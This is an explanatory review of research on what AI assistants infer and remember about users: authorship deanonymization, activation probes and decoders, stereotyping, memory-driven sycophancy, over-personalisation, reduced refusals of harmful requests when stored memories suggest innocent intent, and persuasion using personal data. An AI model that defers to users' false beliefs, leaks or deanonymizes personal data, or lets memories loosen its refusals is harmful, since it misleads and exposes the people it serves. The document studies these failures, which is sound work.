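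*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify an author from a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 confidential reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of those by people with more than 500 posts in the past year. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, so someone misusing it could tell which guesses were likely to be correct.

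Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy at naming a story's author depended on how much of that person's writing it had probably processed in training. It did not correctly attribute any of the 91 stories by writers it rated as unknown to it. Most people have published little, so an assistant is much more likely to guess their age or health than their name.

Web search partly removes that limit. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, removed names and other direct identifiers, and had AI agents try to identify the users. The agents correctly identified 226 and named the wrong person for 25, for $1 to $4 per profile. These users had openly linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. A skilled investigator would also notice the signals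 the agents relied on, as Lermen and colleagues point out, but following them up now costs very little.

### Probes

These experiments show what a model can work out about a user when asked, but not whether an assistant makes similar guesses while helping someone bake a cake. To investigate that, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Information about the user encoded in these numbers is called an internal representation. It isn't stored as text, so it never appears in a written profile.

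A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is a list of activations from one point in the model, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a fixed offset. The product w · h is calculated like the numerator of the similarity formula for retrieving memories, and the probe adds b to it. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the total z into a probability p between 0 and 1. To train a probe for gender, researchers collect conversations by users of known gender and record h for each. They then adjust w and b, but not the language model itself, until p is high for men and low for women.

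*What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports readings from such a probe. A neutral message produced a total of 2.75, which the sigmoid converts to a 94% probability of "male". "Dad of three" raised the total to 5.5, or 99.6%, and "Mum of three" lowered it to zero, or 50%. Both phrases moved the total by the same amount, but the neutral reading was already so far towards "male" that "mum" did not produce a reading of "female". That neutral reading could reflect the model's own default or the conversations that the probe's trainers chose.

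Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard*, built probes to infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an openly available chatbot model from Meta. They needed many conversations with users whose attributes were known, so they had a language model play the users. They then added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the activations at that point. The best probes were 98% accurate for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

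Chen and colleagues then showed 19 people the readings on a dashboard beside the chat. *Language Models Model Us* reports that their average accuracy across the attributes rose from about 55% early in a conversation to about 80% later, but warns that seeing the readings may have changed how people wrote. Users could also correct a reading, and the system would then alter the model's activations to match.

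### What word counts can explain

Garg (*How High Is 0.6?*, October 2026) reanalysed these probes by training an ordinary classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of n-grams (short sequences of words or characters) and not Llama's activations. The classifier reached 92% to 98% accuracy, depending on the attribute, compared with 94% to 98% for the probes that Chen and colleagues had built for reading. Each probe's accuracy was within the classifier's margin of error.

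This undercuts the probes as evidence because a model's activations come from the text it reads. If the role-played older users keep mentioning grandchildren, a word counter can learn to label them as old. A probe can do the same by detecting traces of the word "grandchildren" in h, even if the model has drawn no conclusion about anyone's age. Garg therefore measures how much of the available room above the word counts a probe recovers:

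U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score from simple features of the text, and the ceiling is the best possible score using all of the text. With a floor of 0.95, a probe score of 0.97 and a ceiling of 1, U would be 0.4. If the true floor were 0.97, U would be zero, so underestimating the floor by only 0.02 would raise U from zero to 0.4.

The same arithmetic means that the reanalysis does not show that Llama lacks a user model. The conversations were easy enough to classify that word counts alone scored 95%, so even a model that tracked its users perfectly could score only five percentage points more. A model that represents the user as old would therefore give nearly the same results as one that merely carries the word "grandchildren" forward. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

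A harder test would be to train the probe on one kind of text and try it on another, where the familiar words no longer help. Garg reports such a test for a different kind of probe, one that predicts whether a statement is true. After training on comparisons of numbers, the probes were right about Spanish–English translations 97% of the time, while a classifier based on word counts scored 49%, no better than chance. The dashboard's 19 users provided a small test of this sort, because real people don't write to a script, but a word-count classifier might also have reached 80% on their chats.

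### Steering

Researchers can also change the activations, which they call steering, and see whether the answers change. Chen and colleagues multiply the probe's weights for the desired attribute by a chosen strength N and add the result to h in some of the model's layers. The user's message stays the same, so if the answer now suits an older person, word counts can't explain the difference. Steering tests whether a representation can affect the model's behaviour, whereas a probe's accuracy shows only that some information is present.

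The probes that Chen and colleagues built for steering scored lower than Garg's word counts at identifying user attributes, but those scores do not measure whether the probes can change an answer. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to several openly available chatbots. They measured how cues in the conversation changed the internal representation and how changing that representation affected the output, and found a causal effect in every model they tested.

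Steering can show that a model's representation of the user is able to control its answers, but not how much it normally does, because strong steering can put the model into a state that no ordinary message would produce. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, found that as they increased the steering strength, replies mentioned the chosen group more and more, until they contained only its name.

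### Decoders that answer questions

A probe can detect only the attribute its trainers chose. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a more flexible tool, a language model called a decoder that answers questions about another model's activations. In their example, they instruct a model to be a pirate and then ask it what colour the sky is. They train the decoder to use the model's activations to answer questions such as "What is the model's goal?" Some of the training data includes only the activations from the question about the sky, so that the decoder can't just copy the instruction.

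Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a research organisation that studies the internals of AI systems, applied this to user models in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They trained decoders for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. In one training example, the model receives a note that the user exercises a few times a month, then a question about how many calories the user should eat. The decoder has to recover the exercise habit from the model's activations on the calorie question.

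Researchers trained a decoder to match what a model's answers imply about a user, which may differ from the truth. They call this the model's revealed belief. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that they live in Japan. If the researchers checked the decoder only against the user's real address, a correct reading of a mistaken belief would look like an error.

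On real conversations, the decoder for the smaller Llama gave the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time. These figures are modest, since random guessing between two genders would be right about half the time. The revealed belief was also difficult to measure. When the researchers asked the model to write a story about the user, the main character was nearly always female, whoever the user was. They found workable questions only for gender, and only in the smaller model.

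The evidence from changing the activations is stronger. A decoder that read a single middle layer identified attributes about as well as one that read every layer, but only the latter could reliably steer the model's answers. Choi and colleagues also identified groups of neurons, the model's small computing units, that pushed its answers towards France, India or South Korea. When they strengthened one of these groups, the decoder's readings shifted along with the model's answers, although they had never trained the decoder on such changes. This suggests that the decoder tracks something that affects the model's answers, which is why researchers also consider decoders for auditing.

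### Stereotypes

An assistant can also draw conclusions about a user from very weak evidence. Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates to test three small open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. In some, the simulated user said nothing about themselves but asked about foods and drinks (such as miso soup or beer), hobbies or character traits that people stereotypically associate with a group.

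The probes' readings shifted with the topic of conversation, sometimes by a lot. A probe on Gemma classed the user as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of conversations on stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Garg's objection has less force here because Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on short introductions, such as one in which the user says they are 16. A word counter trained on the same text would not have learned to link miso soup with Asian users, so the associations must come from the model. Even so, a probe might be detecting the subject of the conversation rather than a conclusion about the user.

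Some answers suggest that the models applied the stereotype to the user. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, the user asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", and Llama wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating an identity reduced the effect but did not always remove it. For some groups, including non-binary and white users, Gemma's probe favoured the stereotyped group over the one the user had named at the start. Llama was less affected, but its probe still gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where gender stereotypes clashed with what the user had said. All three models are much smaller than those behind the leading assistants, so the percentages may not apply to those assistants.

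### What a user can correct

Ana could edit or delete a saved entry such as "Ana has a daughter", but she can't view or edit a guess that exists only in the model's activations. She can say that the cake is for her niece, and this will often work. More than 90% of the time, Llama's probes still gave the user's stated attribute after six further rounds of neutral conversation. But someone who doesn't want an assistant to guess their age can correct a wrong guess only by giving their real age, which the assistant may then save.

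Users cannot reliably find out what an assistant has inferred about them by asking it. Neplenbroek and colleagues had users ask about their own race, gender or other attributes after a conversation full of stereotypes. The models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, even where the probe results had shifted sharply. In the Transluce experiments, the larger Llama correctly gave the user's gender 26% of the time when asked an open question, while the decoder recovered it 47% of the time.

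A dashboard like Chen and colleagues' could help, but it requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial assistants don't have. It would also be better at replacing the model's guess about a user than at removing it. Neplenbroek and colleagues could usually steer a model towards the identity a user had stated, but when they steered towards "no information", some answers mentioned the stereotyped group more often.

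Starting a new chat clears the activations, because the model computes them afresh from the text it receives, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Published writers can delete their old posts, but models already trained on them will keep what they learned. Desai and colleagues also found that having an AI reword a text only partly hides its author. Any saved profile carries over to a new chat unless the user turns memory off.

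## How a stored profile changes the answers a user gets

Suppose Ana once told her assistant that natural foods don't affect blood sugar, and the software saved this belief alongside her diabetes and her credit card debt. Months later, she opens a new chat and asks whether honey is healthier than sugar for baking. She could get any of these replies:

| What the model does | Possible reply |
|---|---|
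| Answers without a profile | Honey is mostly sugar. It has traces of other nutrients, but too little to matter in a cake. |
| Uses the relevant fact | The same, plus a warning that honey will also raise her blood sugar. |
| Defers to her belief | Honey is a good choice for her because it is natural and won't affect her blood sugar. |
| Adds an unrelated fact | Honey is mostly sugar, and a cheap brand would help her pay off her credit card. |

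The second reply is better than the first. The third shows sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The fourth shows over-personalisation, which means using personal information where it doesn't help. Both failures can happen without anyone meaning Ana harm, since she supplied every entry herself.

Researchers measure how user context changes a model's answers by asking it the same question with and without that context and comparing the replies. Deciding which differences are errors is harder.

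### Agreeing with the user

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used context from real people. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person behaved badly in all ten cases. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong.

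| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its reply. Some of the increase in sycophancy with full conversations had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length still raised sycophancy by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Llama's figures are also the least reliable, because the researchers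 had to discard more than a third of the students' conversations, which made the model produce nonsense.

In a second experiment, the students rated how closely explanations of US policy matched their own political views. Giving the model the students' conversations made no significant difference overall. But where the model could infer a student's politics accurately, its explanations moved towards that student's views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The shift is small, and the researchers tested only two models and used conversations instead of profiles.

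### PersistBench and its baseline

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. The researchers gave 18 models sets of 4 to 16 invented memories, some of which recorded the user's beliefs, and asked 200 questions that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97.8% of the questions by deferring to those beliefs.

PersistBench's scoring and choice of questions raised this figure. It ran each question three times and counted it as failed if any reply was sycophantic. With one try per question, the median failure rate is about 87%. It also used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made other models fail. The results therefore show that most models do badly on cases selected for difficulty, but not how often an ordinary user would meet one.

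The researchers also removed the memories and asked five of the models the same 200 questions. On average, about 30% of the results still counted as failures, even though the models had no stored beliefs to defer to. One reason is that models are somewhat agreeable even without memory, partly because of how companies train them. The other is that the judge, a separate language model that scored the replies, still had access to the memories. If an assistant without Ana's profile described the benefits of honey, the judge could mark the reply as deferring to her belief.

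Some failures with memory switched on are presumably coincidences of the same kind, so the gap between the two conditions measures memory's effect better than the 97.8% does. That gap is still large. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a study of memory search in personal agents, found a smaller gap. Sycophancy averaged 19.3% without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it.

The content of the memories also matters. When Pulipaka and colleagues replaced each user's memories with someone else's in a sample of 50 questions, sycophancy fell from 59–100% to 6–42%, depending on the model. The models still received a set of memories, so extra text alone can't explain a drop of that size.

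### How memory loses a correction

When Ana first said that natural foods don't affect blood sugar, the assistant may well have corrected her. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, investigated what happens to such corrections. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, built a test called MIST from questions with known answers. For each one, language models wrote a conversation in which a user expresses a plausible misconception and an assistant responds. A memory system then processed the conversation, and the researchers put the question to a model that had the resulting memories. They calculated:

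sycophancy rate = correct answers that switched to the user's misconception / all answers that were correct without context

The denominator leaves out questions the model couldn't answer in the first place, so ordinary ignorance doesn't count as sycophancy.

On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% when it received the full conversation and 41.2% when it received memories from Mem0, a commercial memory service. The rate was 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep, two competing services. On science and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

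The memories did more harm than the full conversation because they left out much of the assistant's side. Mem0 stored an average of 1.3 short memories for each moral conversation, mostly from what the user said. It might keep Ana's belief about natural foods but drop the assistant's explanation of why it was wrong. When the simulated assistant challenged the misconception instead of supporting it, the rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. With Zep, which seems to retain some of the assistant's side, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user then admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%. Summaries of similar length that kept both sides cut Mem0's rate on the moral dilemmas from 41.0% to 12.8%, so shortening the conversation was not in itself the problem.

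The effects were largest on moral questions, where it is least clear what counts as an error. Bensal and colleagues used dilemmas with strong public agreement about the right action, but an assistant arguably has more reason to consider a user's moral views than their mistakes about chemistry. When the user's stored belief was correct, the model also fixed roughly 40% of the science answers it had first got wrong.

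*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping the whole conversation doesn't always help. Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of the benchmark's factual questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 62% with the full past dialogue, and to between 56% and 63% depending on which of seven memory systems it used. MIST and MemSyco-Bench tested different models and used different kinds of conversation. In MIST, the assistant often corrects the user, so a model with the full text can read the correction. The MemSyco-Bench conversations contain habits and preferences that give no one a reason to object. For example, a user may say how much they like a city, and the model may later wrongly name it as the country's capital.

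A model can answer wrongly even when the memory system finds the right memory. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 61% to 62% of the errors in three memory systems occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant information. Changed preferences were especially difficult. The model was right 53% of the time when Mem0 retrieved only a user's new preference, but 26% of the time when Mem0 retrieved the old one as well. A profile that lists Ana's debt as both €9,000 and €6,000 could cause the same problem, even if both figures are dated.

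Users who doubt an answer might ask, "Are you sure?" In these tests, that question lowered DeepSeek's average performance in all four memory set-ups.

### Unwanted details and missing options

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could ignore a user's profile when it was irrelevant to the question. On questions unrelated to the user's recorded interests, GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references. It scored 78 with simple retrieval and 38 with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarises memories.

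One cause is the retrieval step. Software that ranks memories by similarity will always rank one first, even if none is relevant, and the systems in this study usually returned something. The researchers also measured attention, which determines how strongly each part of the input influences the model's computation. Adjusted for length, the memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. This is consistent with the memories reducing the question's influence on the reply, though attention alone doesn't prove that they caused the poor replies.

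Pulipaka and colleagues tested a similar failure, which they call cross-domain leakage. It occurs when a memory from one part of someone's life distorts an answer about another, as Ana's debt did in the honey example. The median failure rate was 53% over three tries and about 28% on a single try. Rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3 that reasons before it answers. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because a human annotator disagreed with about a third of the failures that the automated judge flagged in a sample. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduced leakage by an average of 8.8% by grouping memories by subject.

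In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (August 2026) tested 13 models with a user profile, with retrieved conversations, with both, and with neither. The profile listed ten attributes, including age, job, finances and mental health. It caused most of the irrelevant personalisation, while retrieved conversations alone had little effect on most models. On a scale where 100 means no needless references, the profile lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 100 to 12, but GPT-5.4-mini's only to 97. Adding a profile also reduced accuracy by up to 4.3% in three standard tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge, even though the user's attributes had no bearing on the correct answers.

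A needless mention of her debt might annoy Ana, but at least she would notice it. She is less likely to notice what an answer leaves out. If she asks for ways to relax after work, an assistant that knows about her diabetes and debt might suggest walking and home cooking, and never mention the choir or pottery class she would have enjoyed. To measure this narrowing, Wang, Wu and colleagues put 100 open-ended questions to models on behalf of 50 simulated people. They pooled the suggestions for each question and marked which ones would be useful to each person. They then calculated:

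useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|

In this formula, A is the set of useful suggestions, C is the set the model gave, and the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. With a profile, GPT-5.4's recall fell from 87% to 34%.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In a regression on 200 pairs of people and questions, the researchers estimated that a profile reduced recall by only 5.5 percentage points. Some people may also want a shorter list. But the useful suggestions that models left out varied with the person's gender, age and physical health, which suggests that some of the narrowing came from stereotypes.

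A model that stops mentioning the profile can still leave out useful options. When the researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to consider first whether it needed the personal information, its score for avoiding irrelevant references to that information rose from 16 to 91, but its recall of useful suggestions rose only from 31% to 39%.

The same tendencies affect the actions agents take. *Beyond Similarity* reports that memories can bias the settings an agent chooses when it uses a tool. An agent that knows about Ana's debt might book her the cheapest hotel for a trip her employer is paying for, and she might not find out until she arrives.

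### Harmless facts and harmful requests

A profile can also make an assistant less likely to refuse a dangerous request. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, call this intent legitimation. A true and harmless fact about the user, such as a hobby or an illness, leads the model to infer an innocent purpose for a request it would otherwise refuse. This happens without the user wording the request to get around the safeguards or anyone planting false entries in the assistant's memory.

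The PS-Bench test sends the same harmful requests to five models with and without memories drawn from simulated people's everyday conversations. Without memory, GPT-4o gave a harmful reply 14.5% of the time. With memory, the rate was between 24.5% and 29.3%, depending on the memory system. Across all five models, the relative increase ranged from 15.8% to 243.7%. The largest increase was for DeepSeek-V3.2, which went from 9.0% to 30.9%, and it sounds more dramatic in relative terms because the starting rate was low.

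Adding conversations about a single theme, such as loneliness or money trouble, to the model's memory increased harmful replies mainly when the theme matched the subject of the request. This supports the paper's explanation, because memories that merely distracted the model should have had similar effects on every subject.

Two other pieces of evidence are weaker. In Qwen3-8B, adding memories moved the model's activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones. But the memories are harmless text, so they could cause some of that shift without changing what the model infers about the user's purpose. The researchers also had agents look for memories that might excuse a request and add a reminder not to use them that way. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's harmful replies by 19% to 32%. With two of the three memory systems, the rate fell below its level without memory, which suggests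 the reminder made the model more cautious in general.

A nurse will sometimes have a good reason to ask about dangerous doses, so a profile that mentions the job is relevant. But the model usually can't check the reason, and the profile would mention the job even if the nurse had a different one.

### Simulated users and automated judges

Most of these tests rely on memories that language models wrote. Even Jain and colleagues, who used real conversations, built the profiles with their own simple method because companies don't open their products' memory features to this kind of testing. The results therefore show how models respond to profiles like those in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but not how often the products themselves fail. Companies have also released newer models since these tests.

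Simulated profiles can be unrealistically complete. Wang, Wu and colleagues gave every simulated person a value for all ten attributes. A real profile might contain someone's job and favourite foods but nothing about their health, so a model would have fewer chances to misuse personal information.

Automated judges add another source of error. In a sample of 50 replies, the judge in PersistBench agreed with a human annotator 78% of the time on whether a reply was sycophantic. People also disagreed among themselves about how severe the failures were. Wang, Wu and colleagues report agreement of 84% to 90% for their judge, but their annotators saw the judge's score and reasoning before assessing them, which makes agreement more likely. MIST avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions, and it still found more sycophancy when models had memory.

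Most of the tests also consist of a single question, while a real conversation gives the user a chance to object. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore placed 150 of their questions at the end of conversations with three to five user messages. Sycophancy and leakage stayed close to their earlier levels. However, a language model played the user, and it didn't know what was in the profile. A user like Ana, who knows her own details, could have told the assistant to leave her credit card out of its answer.

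There may be no general rule for when personalisation is welcome. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a reference to someone's mood could be out of place in a factual answer but comforting in a conversation about mental health. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collects users' own preferences between replies that use memory in different ways, rather than setting a fixed rule.

### When ignoring the profile is the error

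An assistant that has a user's nut allergy on record but suggests a birthday cake recipe with ground almonds makes a more serious mistake than one that mentions a credit card for no reason. The allergy also matters outside cooking, such as when the user wants help planning a trip. A rule that limited health information to health questions would prevent the assistant from taking the allergy into account in such cases.

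PersistBench includes 100 questions that a model can answer well only if it uses the stored memories. Replies that used only some of the relevant facts counted as failures. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2% of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 23% and GPT-4o on 53%. GPT-5.2 failed this often even though it had the lowest rates of sycophancy and leakage of all 18 models. A model can use relevant memories reliably and still keep leakage fairly low. Claude Opus 4.5 did both, with a leakage rate of 18%, but it was sycophantic on 87.5% of the questions designed to test for that.

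Simple restrictions on memory use tend to remove useful personalisation along with the harmful kind. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. At the strictest setting, leakage disappeared and average sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate and found a similar trade-off. The instruction helped in at least some set-ups when a memory conflicted with the evidence, but worsened performance by 13 to 21 percentage points on requests that called for personal advice.

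A user with an allergy can't be sure an assistant will suggest safe recipes just because it correctly says what it remembers about their diet, since recalling a fact and applying it are separate abilities. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) points out that earlier tests of personalisation did not check both abilities for the same preference.

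## How much personal knowledge adds to persuasion

Suppose someone instructs Ana's assistant to persuade her to support a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The assistant could give the usual arguments. It could also use her profile to point out that €1,500 a month would clear her credit card debt in four months. Even if the personal version changes her mind, the profile may have made no difference, because the usual arguments might have convinced her too.

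Researchers therefore need to measure two separate quantities:

persuasive effect = Y(AI) − Y(no persuasion)

added effect of personal data = Y(AI with data) − Y(same AI without data)

Y is people's average attitude at the end of the experiment, with higher values closer to the AI's side. If the AI always had personal data, or never did, the experiment cannot show how much that data adds to persuasion, even if the overall persuasive effect is large.

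### How persuasive AI is

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, though results varied widely between studies. Only one of the studies gave an AI personal data.

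*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. In its first experiment, a chat with an AI raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign-style video. The video lasted a minute at most, while the typical chat contained more than 600 words from the AI, so some of the advantage may come from longer exposure.

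To look for the tactics behind these effects, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten tactics, such as asking about the user's situation. Each additional point for urging the user to act, for example by signing a petition, was associated with a shift in attitude that was 0.38 points larger on a five-point scale. The shift was 0.33 points smaller for each additional point for rebutting the user.

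These correlations do not show that the tactics worked, because the model chose its tactics after reading the user's replies. If Ana writes that she is starting to agree, the model may well suggest a petition. If she objects, it is more likely to rebut her. In both cases her attitude would explain the tactic. Chen, Kalla and Le compared conversations by the same model under the same instructions, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the users still differ. Ratings for personal questions and tailored replies have the same problem, since an open-minded user may also give the model more information to use.

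Random assignment would solve this problem, and the researchers did randomise one instruction, to argue from facts and evidence. The instruction had no overall benefit. In their second experiment, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, studied 900 people who each debated a human or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition, such as keeping the penny in circulation, before and after debating it for about ten minutes. Those who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who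 debated a human without it.

That comparison changes both the debater and the personal data available, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents the 81.2% as the gain from personal data alone and cites it as evidence that personalisation plays a decisive role.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data measures how much the data adds. Salvi and colleagues first reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, fixes a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07). The odds ratio for GPT-4 with the data compared with a human was 1.812. Because odds ratios multiply, dividing 1.812 by 1.487 gives the ratio for GPT-4 without the data compared with a human, which is about 1.22, or 22%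 higher odds.

If someone starts with an even chance of being persuaded, 48.7% higher odds would raise that chance to about 60%. The interval runs from just under 50% to about 70%, so the experiment is consistent with either no benefit from the data or a large one.

The format may have limited what GPT-4 could do with the data. According to an earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), the researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Its arguments were very similar in style with and without the data. Human debaters who received the data did no better than those who didn't, but they had to spend some of their limited debate time reading it.

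### Personal data beside training and prompting

A much larger study measured this more precisely for political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

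The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. The simplest was to add the person's initial rating, and their explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The second was to train models on conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, including age, gender and political party. In the third, a reward model used all this information to predict which of several draft replies would persuade the person most, and the chatbot sent that one.

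Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point. The table compares this effect with the effects of other changes.

| Change | Added shift in attitude |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 points |
| Ten times the computing power in pre-training | 1.59 points |
| Telling the model to argue from facts, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 points |
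| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, for openly available models | 2.32 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 points |

Personal data added the least to persuasion, but how it compares with training depends on the model. The persuasion reward model added only 0.63 points for commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively.

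The data may have added so little because a model without a file on Ana can still read what she writes during the conversation. By the third reply it may know her opinion and her reasons. The 0.43 points measure only the value of having such information in advance, since the model without the file could also adapt to her.

The amount of information seems to matter more than personal knowledge. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The most persuasive settings were also less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The falsehoods were probably a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasion, because telling one model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

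### Donation appeals and advertisements

A written appeal can't be adjusted in response to the reader's replies, so knowing about the reader in advance might matter more. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested this with short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. They sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each person saw six posts by humans or GPT-4.5. Some were generic, some addressed the person's own group, and some addressed a very different group. Participants could then give away some or all of a ten-cent bonus.

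In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about a quarter of a cent. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first, so better AI writing can't explain why the results differed. Readers also didn't rate GPT-4.5's tailored posts as more persuasive than its generic ones.

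Tailoring posts to the wrong group more clearly reduced their persuasiveness. In the second experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's mismatched posts 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 4.94 for its generic posts. An assistant that mistook Ana's test strips for her father's, or the other way round, might likewise be more persuasive with a general appeal.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by AI with advertisements written by humans. When both wrote for people high in openness or neuroticism, participants preferred the AI's advertisements 51.1% of the time, a statistical tie. In a separate experiment, where the advertisements used general principles such as authority or scarcity, participants preferred the AI's 59.1% of the time. The study did not compare tailored with untailored advertisements, so the higher figure does not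 show that general principles work better than tailoring.

Matz and colleagues (2024) found a clearer benefit, reporting that AI messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than unmatched ones. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues contrast these results with Hackenburg's. Both could be right, because the two teams used different kinds of personal information and different topics.

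### Heart rate and pupil size

A headset or watch could also provide information that the user never puts into words. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In half the conversations, the model received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. Participants learned about this only after the second of four conversations.

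Before they knew, people rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, their attitudes shifted 0.57 points more on a seven-point scale when the chatbot had the signals. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals, compared with 12 of 46 without them.

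The results don't show that the signals caused these differences. The model received the signals with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and the researchers removed both together. The model also asked fewer questions when it had both, and this more assertive style could have come from the instructions. In a preliminary test, judges almost always noticed emotional adaptation when the model had both the instructions and the signals, but seldom when it had only one of them. That test measured visible changes in wording, not persuasion. A better control would give the model the same instructions with another person's heartbeat.

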